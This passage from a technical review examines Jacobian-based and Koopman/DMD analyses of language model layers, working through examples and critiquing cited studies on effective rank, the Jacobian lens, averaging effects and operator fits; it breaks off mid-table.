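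The higher effective ranks are less reliable than the lower ones. For Llama and most of the OLMo products, Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values, so no effective rank could exceed 512. The true value for Llama's last layer may be well above 436. The cap matters much less for a result as low as 6.7.

The cap also affects the comparison with untrained OLMo, because it may have made the untrained value too low. The reported effective rank of OLMo's whole stack fell from 326 before training to 42 after, a factor of about 8. The paper calls this a fall of two orders of magnitude, but that is only true if the trained stack is compared with the last layer of the untrained network, whose effective rank was 4,006.

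The product is also only an approximation of the full model's derivative, because each factor describes a layer acting on a token in isolation, while the state entering the next layer comes from running the model on the whole passage.

Fernando and Guitchounts then tested whether non-normality causes the narrowing. A Schur decomposition writes J as Q(Λ + N)Q*, where Q* changes to new perpendicular axes and Q changes back, Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. A normal matrix has N = 0. The two-by-two example already has this form, and the only nonzero entry of its N is the 2 in the upper right corner. Deleting it leaves the diagonal matrix with the same eigenvalues and raises the effective rank from 1.01 to 1.95.

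They applied the same operation to the averaged Jacobian of every layer and multiplied the results. In two control calculations, they replaced N with a random matrix of the same overall size, or kept Λ and N but chose the axes at random. The table gives the effective rank of the whole stack:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B, trained | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
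| N unchanged | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| N doubled | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| N replaced by a random matrix | 216 | 349 | – |
| Random axes | 16.5 | 305 | – |

Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models but had almost no effect in untrained OLMo. Replacing N with random entries of the same overall size widened the channel, so the amount of non-normality is not enough to explain the narrowing. The narrowing also depends on how N is arranged and, in OLMo, on the axes.

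However, Llama's effective rank without N is still only 45 out of a possible 512 or more. Its unequal eigenvalues and the way the axes of different layers line up therefore together account for at least as much of the narrowing as N does. The axes are also not unique, because reordering the eigenvalues gives a different Q and N. Finally, the experiment changed a product of matrices, not the language model itself, so it does not show that the model needs this structure to predict text.

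### Which coordinates the layers amplify

Fernando and Guitchounts also looked at whether the hidden-state coordinates that the layers amplify follow a pattern. The length of column i of J measures how strongly a small change in coordinate i affects the output. They linked each coordinate to the 20 others it correlated with most strongly across the passages, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the coordinates into 6 to 87 groups per layer.

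In trained OLMo, coordinates with links spread over many groups had longer columns than coordinates with links mostly inside one group. The difference was statistically significant at 24 of the 32 layers, compared with 14 layers a third of the way through training and none before training. The difference was modest, typically about a quarter of a standard deviation. With three other clustering methods, the effect appeared in only 13% to 38% of OLMo's layers instead of 75%.

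Gemma showed the same pattern as OLMo at only four of its 42 layers and the opposite pattern at 13, most of them strongly non-normal. The groups do not come from training, since they accounted for more of the Jacobian than random groups did at all 32 layers of untrained OLMo.

### Comparing 98% complex eigenvalues with chance

About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians were complex in every model and at every layer. Since complex eigenvalues indicate rotation, Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers pass information through rotations at every depth. They do not compare this percentage with the percentage for a random matrix.

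Almost all eigenvalues of a large random matrix are also complex. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub proved that an n-by-n matrix with independent, normally distributed entries has, on average, about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues when n is large, a result restated in *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016). *Integrable Structure of Ginibre's Ensemble of Real Random Matrices* gives a more exact formula, which adds about one half. On average, 71% of the eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix are real. For n = 4,096, the expected number of real eigenvalues is 51.6, or 1.3%.

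If exactly 98% of Llama's eigenvalues are complex, about 82 are real. The number of real eigenvalues in a random matrix of this size has a standard deviation of only 5.5, so Llama would have clearly more than expected by chance, and slightly less rotation by this count. This may be because the Jacobians are partly symmetric, since a fully symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. The elliptic ensemble, whose random matrices mix a symmetric part with an antisymmetric one, would be a fairer comparison for the late layers. It appears in *Asymptotics of the real eigenvalue distribution for the real spherical ensemble* (2025).

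The count also doesn't measure how far a matrix turns its input. Fernando and Guitchounts treated an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part was larger than a millionth. A pair such as 1 ± 0.001i is well above this threshold but turns a vector by only 0.06 degrees per layer. Their plots of OLMo's eigenvalues are better evidence that training introduces rotation. Before training, the eigenvalues beyond the first layer cluster tightly around 1. After training, they spread out to much larger imaginary parts.

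### Whether successive layers stretch the same directions

If each layer most strongly stretched the directions that the previous layer stretched, small differences would grow very quickly through the network. Published results appear to conflict on whether layers align in this way.

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, studied more than 30 language models and found that their layers were aligned, meaning that different layers had nearly the same leading input directions and nearly the same leading output directions. For each layer, they calculated R, the Jacobian of the correction without the identity, with the rest of the prompt in place. If two layers are aligned, writing one layer's R in terms of the other's leading directions gives a nearly diagonal matrix. The matrices were close to diagonal in trained models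 but not in untrained ones.

This alignment increased during training in the Pythia 6.9B and 12B models, especially between neighbouring layers. Across models, alignment accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. However, the models differ in their training data and methods, so the correlation does not show that alignment improves performance.

Fernando and Guitchounts instead compared the output directions of each layer with the input directions of the next. With the identity included, the average overlap in Llama was 0.016, the value expected for unrelated directions. In OLMo it rose from 0.016 to 0.032 during training. Without the identity, the average overlap was 0.019 in Llama and 0.060 in trained OLMo, where it reached 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14.

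Farid compared the stretching of individual layers with that of the whole network. He used eight 16-token prompts and training checkpoints of two small models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. For each layer, he took the logarithm of the Jacobian's largest singular value and subtracted the growth in the norm of the hidden state. He also calculated a coherence ratio, which divides the logarithm of the whole stack's largest singular value by the sum of the logarithms for the individual layers. This ratio omits the correction for norm growth. A ratio of 1 means that each layer's most stretched output direction lines up with the input direction to which the next layer is most sensitive.

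| | Pythia-70M, before training | After training | Pythia-160M, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average layer exponent, beyond norm growth | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent per layer of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence ratio | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Training made the individual layers of Pythia-70M much more sensitive. With norm growth factored out, the typical stretch in a layer's most sensitive direction rose from about 2-fold to 10-fold. The stretch per layer over the whole stack increased only from 2.4-fold to about 3-fold, because the sensitive directions of successive layers became less aligned.

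All three kinds of result can occur in the same network, such as a stack of six identical layers that each map (x, y) to (x, y + 3x). Each layer's correction depends only on x and changes only y, so Aubry and colleagues' method would find perfect alignment. The output direction of one correction is at right angles to the input direction of the next, so the kind of overlap that Fernando and Guitchounts measured is zero when the identity is left out. The largest singular value is 3.30 for each layer but only 18.1 for the product of all six, because what one layer adds to y does not change what the next one adds. Farid's coherence ratio is then log 18.1 / (6 log 3.30) = 0.40.

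The findings still differ on the effect of training, which increased the overlap between outputs and next inputs in OLMo but lowered the coherence ratio in the Pythia models. OLMo is 40 to 100 times larger than the two Pythia models. Farid's ratio also depends on only the most stretched direction of a 16-token state, while the OLMo figures cover 64 directions of one isolated token. Calculating both measures for the same model would show which of these differences matters.

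### A linear map that reproduces the output

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructed a matrix he calls the detached Jacobian, which gives a network's output when multiplied by its input. The ordinary Jacobian does not generally do this. He runs the model on a prompt and records the scale factors in the normalisation steps, the nonlinear factors in the activation functions, and the attention weights. He then treats these values as constants when taking derivatives, which makes the network linear, with one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's starting vector and adding the results gives the model's final hidden state, with a relative error of about one part in a million.

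For example, the activation function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x) outputs 1.762 at x = 2, where the sigmoid factor is 0.881. Holding that factor constant gives a detached slope of 0.881, and 0.881 × 2 reproduces the output exactly. The true slope is 1.091, because the sigmoid factor also grows with x. If x increases to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109. The true slope gives this rise correctly, but the detached slope gives only 0.088.

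Golden tested the method on six families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of the leading directions of the matrices corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". The matrix for the layers up to a given depth acted on fewer directions as depth increased, as measured by stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value). In a few pilot examples, he also used a matrix from the prompt "The Golden Gate" to steer models towards mentioning the bridge in unrelated sentences.

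A detached Jacobian can therefore show how each input token contributed to an output, given the attention weights and activation factors that the model used. But reproducing the output exactly is weak evidence on its own, because for any nonzero input and output, many matrices map one to the other, including one of rank 1. The interpretation depends on what is held constant.

A detached Jacobian does not measure sensitivity. Golden states that it reproduces the output only at the exact input for which he calculated it, and that it can be very different at a nearby input. Normalisation shows how large the error can be. Lengthening a vector does not change its normalised version, but holding the scale factor constant makes the output appear to grow in proportion. If two conditions differ mainly in how a small change would redirect attention, the ordinary Jacobian includes that effect, provided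 the calculation covers the other tokens, but the detached Jacobian omits it.

Fernando and Guitchounts nevertheless cite Golden's stable ranks as strong evidence that the narrowing in their own products is real. They give these ranks as about 1 to 3 for the whole of Llama 3.2 3B. Both results show that a few directions dominate, but Golden's results describe how the model builds one particular output, while theirs describe how small changes spread through the layers.

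## Averaged Jacobians and the Jacobian lens

A Jacobian depends on the hidden state, so each input in a condition has its own. To describe the whole condition with one matrix, researchers usually average these Jacobians entry by entry, as Fernando and Guitchounts did.

Adding the same small vector δ to the hidden state of every input changes the output, on average, by approximately the averaged Jacobian times δ. The averaged Jacobian does not show how strongly a typical input responds. In the earlier example of a layer that adds y² to x, the rate at which x changes with y is 2 at y = 1 and −2 at y = −1, so the average is 0 even though x depends on y at both points.

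The order of averaging and multiplying layer Jacobians also matters. Suppose two successive layers both multiply a direction by 1 in half of the contexts and by −1 in the other half. Together they always multiply it by 1, so the average for the pair is 1. But the average for each layer is 0, so the product of the averages is 0. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied averaged layer Jacobians when they tested the effect of non-normality. The Jacobian lens instead averages the Jacobian of the whole remaining stack of layers.

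### From a hidden state to a list of words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to know which words a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian from a single text mixes this general tendency with effects specific to that text, so they averaged over many texts. The method has three steps:

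1. For a token at position t and a layer l, calculate the Jacobian of the final hidden state at position t′ with respect to the hidden state h(l) at position t. The position t′ can be t itself or any later position, so the calculation includes effects that attention carries to later tokens.
2. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from a mixture that resembles the model's training data. The result is one matrix J_l per layer.
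3. Multiply a hidden state by J_l, normalise the result, and multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model itself uses to turn its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h))

The default version for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. Other variations, such as holding the attention weights fixed or counting only later positions, gave similar results.

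Replacing J_l with the identity gives the logit lens, an older method that assumes every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. Suppose a model has two tokens, "red" and "Mars", and the two coordinates of its final state are their scores, in that order. For an intermediate state h = (2, 1), the logit lens ranks "red" first. But if the later layers swap the two coordinates on average, J_l has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so J_l h = (1, 2) and the Jacobian lens ranks "Mars" first.

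Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of the model's depth. The lens's readouts were mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they often contained concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the next token. After that, they predicted the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range a workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which a small amount of information is available to many processes at once. They could not tell whether the early layers contain no such concepts or the lens fails to detect them.

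They compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which trains a map for each layer to predict the model's output. On six sets of prompts that required a known but unstated intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably. It outperformed the other two even when averaged over only 10 texts. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, repeated the comparison for one prompt about an animal that spins webs, using the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

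### Splitting a state into token directions

Each row of W_U J_l is a direction in the hidden-state space that corresponds to one token. There are more tokens than coordinates, so a hidden state can be written as a weighted sum of token directions in many ways. In a plane with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), for example, the state (3, 3) is 3 times the first plus 3 times the second, or about 4.24 times the third alone. Gurnee and colleagues look for a sum with no negative weights and few directions, usually at most 25. They call the set of states that such sums can form the J-space.

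In the middle layers, about 25 directions improved the approximation more than random directions did. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what the random directions explained. This small part could still strongly affect the output, so the researchers tested its effect by swapping concepts.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" involves measuring how much of each direction the hidden state contains, exchanging the two amounts, and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" becomes one with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated intermediate fact produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller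 Haiku 4.5.

In another test, they represented each intermediate fact without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the facts. They then split this representation into a sum of 25 token directions and a remainder. The token directions explained only about 10% to 15% of its variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when they held the relevant token directions at their original values. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions, at least for questions that combine two facts.

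### One passage, several tasks

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model the same passage with different tasks. In one experiment, the passage was in Spanish but did not name the language. The model had to continue it, check whether it switched languages partway, name its language, or answer a question that depended on the language, such as which famous author wrote in it. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

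In a second experiment, the model either continued a passage whose lines all had a similar length, stated the length of a line, or gave the first letter of that number. This time they swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every token. The table shows one passage from each experiment:

| Task | Lens readout | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the Spanish passage | "Spanish" appears | Spanish text | Spanish text |
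| Check for a change of language | "Spanish" appears | Yes | Yes |
| Name the language | "Spanish" appears | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | "Spanish" appears | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage with line breaks | No numbers | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
| State the length of a line | Numbers at 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | Numbers at more than 20 tokens | F | S |

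The pattern held across all eight passages in the language experiment and all eleven in the line-length experiment. The language's name appeared about equally often in all the language tasks, but swapping it changed the answer only when the model had to name the language or reason from it. Comparing the readouts alone would have missed this difference, because it doesn't test how the later layers respond to a change in the hidden state, as the swap does.

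The tasks that did not change are harder to interpret. The language experiment did not apply the swap at the passage's tokens, so the model could still have used the "Spanish" direction there to continue the text. The line-length experiment avoids this problem by swapping at every token, but the lens found no numbers while the model was continuing the passage, so there may have been little to swap.

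A third experiment placed one of two questions before a passage. The first asked for the next word, and the second asked for a property of that word, such as its part of speech. In one example, the model correctly answered the first question with an adjective, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens. After the second question, such words appeared at three tokens of the same passage. Only the question had changed, so it must have caused the difference. But the second question also mentioned parts of speech, which may have made related words more likely to appear even if the model worked out the answer in the same way.

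In all these experiments, the lens used the same matrix for every task, so a difference between two readouts reflects a difference in position in activation space. It cannot show that the layers act differently in the two conditions, because J_l is averaged over general text.

### What survives averaging

Some directions have a strong effect in individual contexts but disappear from the average. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions remain. They write K for the Jacobian from a token's intermediate state to the final state τ tokens later. For an input direction v of length 1, they define three quantities:

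- The magnitude a is the average length of the response Kv over all contexts and distances τ. Its logarithm, divided by the number of layers, is a kind of finite-time Lyapunov exponent.
- The lag coherence ρ_τ is lower when responses at different distances point in different directions. To calculate it, they average the responses over τ within each context, take the average length of the results, and divide it by a.
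- The context coherence ρ_c is lower when different contexts respond in different directions. It is the length of the average over all contexts and distances, divided by the average length of the responses within each context.

Multiplying the three quantities cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the length of the averaged Jacobian's response to v. The largest singular value of the averaged Jacobian is therefore

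σ₁ = the maximum over v of ρ_c(v) · ρ_τ(v) · a(v)

This formula separates three reasons a direction can be strong or weak in the average. It holds for any set of matrices, so we can't use it alone to predict anything about language models.

Suppose there are two equally common contexts, A and B, and two distances. Each of three directions affects only itself:

| Direction | Responses in context A | Responses in context B | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Response of the average |
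|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y | +3, +3 | −3, −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z | +2, −1 | +2, −1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |

The response along y is strongest in each context, but the responses from the two contexts cancel out in the average. The response along x is weaker but consistent, so it is strongest in the average. The responses along z partly cancel between one token and the next.

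Ostrow and colleagues also propose lenses for directions whose effects change from token to token. These multiply each Jacobian by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, where ω sets the rate of change that the lens is most sensitive to. Setting ω = π reverses the Jacobian's sign at every odd distance. In the example, the responses of z become −2 and −1, which average to −1.5, while the responses of x cancel. Such a lens might isolate grammatical information that changes with every word, but Ostrow and colleagues have tested the idea only on toy models.

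Their theory fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-space accounts for little of the variance, because a direction can have a consistent effect without varying much itself. However, the theory does not explain why the share is small, since Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging can account for almost none or almost all of the variance.

### Tests on a Bayes filter and a small transformer

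Ostrow and colleagues built a task in which they could control each quantity. Three hidden variables each move around a ring of two or eight positions. At every step, a variable continues its usual movement with probability λ and otherwise jumps to a random position. Each token either reveals all three positions or is blank, so predicting the next token requires remembering earlier ones.

The best possible predictor is a Bayes filter, which keeps track of how likely each position is. While the tokens are blank, the influence of an earlier observation shrinks by the factor λ at each step and turns by the angle θ that the variable normally moves around the ring. If ε is the probability of a revealing token and the movement has no other randomness, a variable's weight in the averaged Jacobian is proportional to

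λ²(1 − ε) / |1 − (1 − ε)λe^(iθ)|

With half of the tokens blank, a variable that stays in place has a weight of 0.53 at λ = 0.8, 0.74 at λ = 0.9 and 0.86 at λ = 0.95. At λ = 0.9, the weight is only 0.37 for a variable that turns by 90 degrees per step and 0.28 for one that turns by 180 degrees.

A key added to control context coherence sometimes reversed how the next token showed a variable's position. The same token could then mean opposite things in different contexts, as with direction y in the example. If both settings are equally common, the effects cancel.

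The Bayes filter matched the theory in all three tests. Ostrow and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on the same tasks until they predicted about as well as the filter. They tested only whether the lens ranked the three variables in the predicted order:

- When the variables differed in λ, the order was correct at both layers in every training run.
- When they differed in speed around the ring, the order was correct in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.
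- When they differed in how often the key reversed them, the order was again as predicted, but the results were noisier. The variable whose effects should have cancelled had a much higher context coherence in the transformer than in the filter.

The researchers also predicted the value of λ at which two variables would swap ranks. The prediction was exact for the filter and off by up to about 0.07 for the transformers. These results support the theory in cases where the researchers knew the hidden variables and could set their properties. Nobody knows the corresponding variables in a large language model, so it is much harder to check which of the three quantities made a direction prominent.

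### Average and individual Jacobians in four language models

An average can also differ greatly from every matrix in it. The diagonal matrices with entries (4, 1) and (1, 4) each stretch one axis four times as much as the other, but their average, with entries (2.5, 2.5), stretches every direction equally.

Ostrow and colleagues looked for this effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. They used 96 texts from 16 datasets, including Wikipedia articles in six languages, computer code, poems and recipes. For each model they calculated 768 Jacobians, from the middle layer to the last layer one token later. They compared the 100 largest singular values and their directions, then reduced the results to two dimensions for plotting. In all four models, the average Jacobian differed visibly from the individual ones.

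This shows that an averaged Jacobian differs from a typical one, but not that the average is misleading. If every Jacobian consists of a shared part plus an unrelated part specific to its context, averaging should remove most of the specific part and leave a matrix that describes the shared part well, even though it looks unlike any individual Jacobian. Strong but opposite effects that cancel could produce the same plots. Measuring the context coherence of each direction could distinguish the two cases.

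### The average Jacobian as a least-squares fit

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) explains the Jacobian lens differently. It treats the averaged Jacobian as an approximation to the linear prediction of later final states from an intermediate state that has the smallest average squared error. Stein's lemma shows that the two are equal if the hidden states follow a normal distribution and the network's function is smooth and does not grow too quickly.

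The function f(h) = h³ shows why the distribution matters. If h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is 3 and the slope of the best-fitting line is also 3. If h is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on a line with slope 1. That line predicts every output exactly but does not describe how the output responds to a small change in h.

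Ostrow and colleagues object that the hidden states of transformers are far from normally distributed, because a few coordinates have extremely large values. This rules out exact equality for real models, but Yan and colleagues do not claim it and give a formula for the gap. In Qwen3-8B, the errors shrank towards the last layers, so the least-squares interpretation is weakest in the early layers. Because hidden states are not normally distributed, an averaged Jacobian can also differ from a linear map fitted by least squares to recorded hidden states, even if both come from the same inputs.

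Yan and colleagues also measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. In these pairs, either the two positions were close together in the text, or at least one held a token that affected, or responded to, many others.

Yan and colleagues then built lenses from only the pairs with the largest Jacobians. On six sets of prompts, a score for how often the lens showed the intermediate concept rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when they kept the top 20% of pairs, but fell to 16.5 with the top 1%. The improvement was uneven, and none of these lenses beat the original on questions that combine several facts. They describe the work as unfinished, but it suggests that the choice of positions can matter as much as the choice of texts.

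### One average for both conditions or one for each

A researcher comparing a task with a control can average the Jacobians over both sets of inputs together or over each set separately. A pooled average puts both conditions on the same scale, so any difference in the readouts comes from the hidden states. But pooling can remove the effect the researcher is looking for. If context A in the example is the task and context B is the control, the conditions differ only along y, which is missing from the pooled average.

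Averaging over general text causes a similar problem. If a direction has a response of 3 in addition problems and 0 elsewhere, and addition problems make up 1% of the texts, its average response is only 0.03.

Separate averages keep the difference along y, with a response of +3 for the task and −3 for the control. Their singular values are identical, though, so the researcher has to compare the matrices themselves. Separate averages also make readouts harder to interpret, because both the hidden state and the matrix now change. If J is the averaged Jacobian and h the average hidden state in each condition, the difference between the readouts before normalisation is

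J_task h_task − J_control h_control = J̄(h_task − h_control) + (J_task − J_control)h̄

where J̄ and h̄ are the means of the two conditions' values. The term with J̄ reflects the difference in position, and the term with h̄ reflects the difference in how the layers act. With a single coordinate, Jacobians of 3 and 1, and hidden states of 2 and 1, the total difference is 5. Position accounts for 2 of this and the layers' action for 3. Reporting both terms avoids mistaking one for the other.

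Separate averages can still hide effects that cancel within a condition. If the response to y is +3 for half of the task inputs and −3 for the other half, the task average is again 0. Averaging the squared lengths of the responses prevents this cancellation and gives 9 for y, compared with 1 for x. This measure loses the direction of the response, so the average is still needed.

The cancellation is also incomplete when the number of inputs is limited. If the responses are +3 or −3 at random, their average typically differs from 0 by about 0.95 with 10 inputs, 0.3 with 100 and 0.09 with 1,000. A condition with fewer inputs will therefore tend to have a larger averaged Jacobian even if the network processes both conditions the same way, so the two averages should use the same number of inputs.

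## Koopman operators and dynamic mode decomposition across layers

A researcher can also describe a layer with a single matrix by fitting it to recorded hidden states, without taking derivatives. The matrix that best predicts the states after a layer from the states before it summarizes the layer's effect on a whole set of inputs. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a method first used on fluid flows, fits such a matrix and then finds its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Koopman theory explains when a matrix can describe a nonlinear system exactly.

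### A nonlinear map that becomes linear

An observable is any function that assigns a number to a state, such as one coordinate, the square of a coordinate, or the state's length. The Koopman operator K turns an observable g into a new observable, which gives the value that g will have one step later:

(Kg)(h) = g(F(h))

The Koopman operator K is linear even when the layer map F is not, because the value of g₁ + g₂ after applying F is the sum of the values of g₁ and g₂ after applying F. However, K acts on a space of functions, which has infinitely many dimensions.

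Sometimes a few observables are enough. An earlier example of a layer whose Jacobian depends on the state was the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y/2). The term y² makes it nonlinear. But if we add z = y² as a third coordinate, the layer turns z into (y/2)² = z/4, so the whole map becomes

(x, y, z) → (x + z, y/2, z/4)

This is multiplication by the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 1/4). It is exact for every state, whereas a Jacobian is accurate only near the state where it is computed.

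The matrix has eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Each has an eigenfunction, an observable that the layer multiplies by that eigenvalue at every step. The layer leaves x + (4/3)y² unchanged, halves y and divides y² by 4. Starting from (0, 3), for example, the state moves to (9, 1.5) and then (11.25, 0.75), and x + (4/3)y² equals 12 at all three points. Since y shrinks towards 0, x approaches 12.

The three coordinates are enough because advancing any of them by one step gives a linear combination of the same three, so the space they span is invariant. Most nonlinear maps have no such short list. If a layer squares its input, predicting x requires x², predicting x² requires x⁴, and so on without end. In practice, researchers choose a finite list of observables and accept an approximation.

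### The algorithm, worked by hand

The simplest choice of observables is the coordinates of the hidden state themselves. DMD then has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of successive hidden states. Put the earlier states into the columns of a matrix X and the later ones, in the same order, into the columns of Y.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and keep only the r largest singular values, with their directions U_r and V_r.
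3. Compute the r-by-r matrix Ã = U_rᵀ Y V_r Σ_r⁻¹. If r includes every direction, this is the matrix A that minimizes the squared error ‖Y − AX‖², written in the coordinates U.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors w of Ã. The modes, which are directions in the original space, are Y V_r Σ_r⁻¹ w.

Take four pairs of two-dimensional states:

| Before the layer | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
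|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the layer | (1.9, 1) | (−0.6, 1) | (1.6, 2) | (2.5, 0) |

The product XXᵀ has 12 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the singular directions of X are the two axes, with singular values √12 ≈ 3.46 and √3 ≈ 1.73. The product YXᵀ has rows (12, −1.5) and (6, 3). Dividing its first column by 12 and its second by 3 gives the fitted matrix A, with rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). A maps (2, 0) to (2, 1), close to the recorded (1.9, 1).

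The eigenvalues of A are 1 ± 0.5i. Their magnitude is 1.12 and their angles are ±27 degrees, so each step lengthens a state by about 12% and rotates it by 27 degrees. The modes are (1, −i) and (1, i). Complex modes come in conjugate pairs, and each pair defines the plane in which the rotation takes place.

### Why 99% of the variance can mean very little

In this example, the squared errors of the fit sum to 0.03 and the squared lengths of the later states sum to 18.78, so the fit explains 99.8% of the total. But the identity baseline, which predicts that the state does not change, has a squared error of 3.78 and explains 80%. A more informative score is the fraction of the baseline's error that the fit removes, which is 1 − 0.03/3.78 ≈ 99%.

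In a residual network, the identity often does much better than 80%. In the 32-layer network described earlier, every layer adds a step of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. The identity explains 50% of the squared length after the first layer and 97% after the last, even if the steps' directions are random.

A real example comes from Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, who used DMD to compare how language models process 57 school and university subjects. For each subject, they fitted one operator of rank 100 to all the layers of Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. They used 100 prompts per subject. The table shows the share of the next state's squared length that the operator explained:

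| Step | Share explained |
|---|---|
| First layer | −0.04 |
| Second layer | 0.35 |
| Third layer | 0.48 |
| Middle layers | about 0.99 |
| Last layer | 0.73 |

Kayal and Dashti conclude that the middle of the network is nearly linear. This does not follow from the numbers alone, because steps about a tenth as long as the state would also give 0.99, even if their directions were unpredictable.

The identity baseline, calculated for five subjects, had an average relative error of 0.245, compared with 0.190 for the fitted operator. The operator's error was therefore 22% lower, or about 40% lower when squared. This suggests that the operator captured something beyond continuity, but far less than a figure of 0.99 suggests. These errors are averaged over all depths. Judging by the shares in the table, the first three steps and the last account for nearly half of the operator's total error, so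 the improvement in the middle layers could be quite different from 22%.

Kayal and Dashti measured errors relative to the full length of the state, so a model can also score well by predicting only what all states share. Suppose every state is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a perpendicular individual part of length 1. Predicting the shared vector for every input explains 99% of the squared length but doesn't distinguish between inputs. Subtracting the average state before fitting removes this advantage.

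In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) subtract the averages and divide the fit's error by the size of the layer's update. This ratio is below 1 when the fit has a smaller error than the identity map. They treat it mainly as a warning that a fit is unreliable, because the ratio can be large for a layer that barely changes the state, even if the absolute error is tiny.

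A fair test also needs prompts that were not used in the fit. A matrix with 4,096 columns can fit up to 4,096 pairs of earlier and later states perfectly, even if the later states are random numbers, as long as the earlier states are linearly independent. Fitting a full matrix to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 prompts will therefore give an error of zero whatever the layer does. The held-out data should consist of whole prompts, because a prompt's states at neighbouring layers are so similar that splitting them between the fitting and test sets would make the test too easy.

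A small error over one layer can become a large one over many. If each layer stretches some direction by a factor of 1.05 and the fitted operator stretches it by 1.10, the predicted state is about 5% too long in that direction after one layer and 4.4 times too long after 32. Kayal and Dashti predicted each state from the true state before it, which stops errors from accumulating. This is a reasonable way to test single-step predictions, but it doesn't justify using the eigenvalues to describe growth over the whole network.

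### One operator for all layers or one for each

Kayal and Dashti use the same operator at every layer, although each layer of a transformer has its own weights. Suppose the state is a single number that one layer doubles from 1 to 2 and the next halves back to 1. Fitting each layer separately gives factors of 2 and 0.5. The least-squares fit for a single shared factor is (1·2 + 2·1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.8, which describes neither layer.

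A shared operator can fit better if the layer can be identified from the state. Suppose the state has two coordinates. The first layer doubles the value and moves it from the first coordinate to the second, and the second layer halves it and moves it back, so the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2) to (1, 0). The matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (2, 0) fits both steps exactly. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the −1 comes from the switching between coordinates. So a shared operator can fit perfectly even when the layers do opposite things, and its eigenvalues need not describe any of the layers. There are many ways for this to happen in a space with thousands of dimensions.

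Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, tested the difference on three language models by fitting an operator to each layer and a pooled operator to all of them. As a yardstick for the eigenvalues, they used the distance between fits to two halves of the same data:

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
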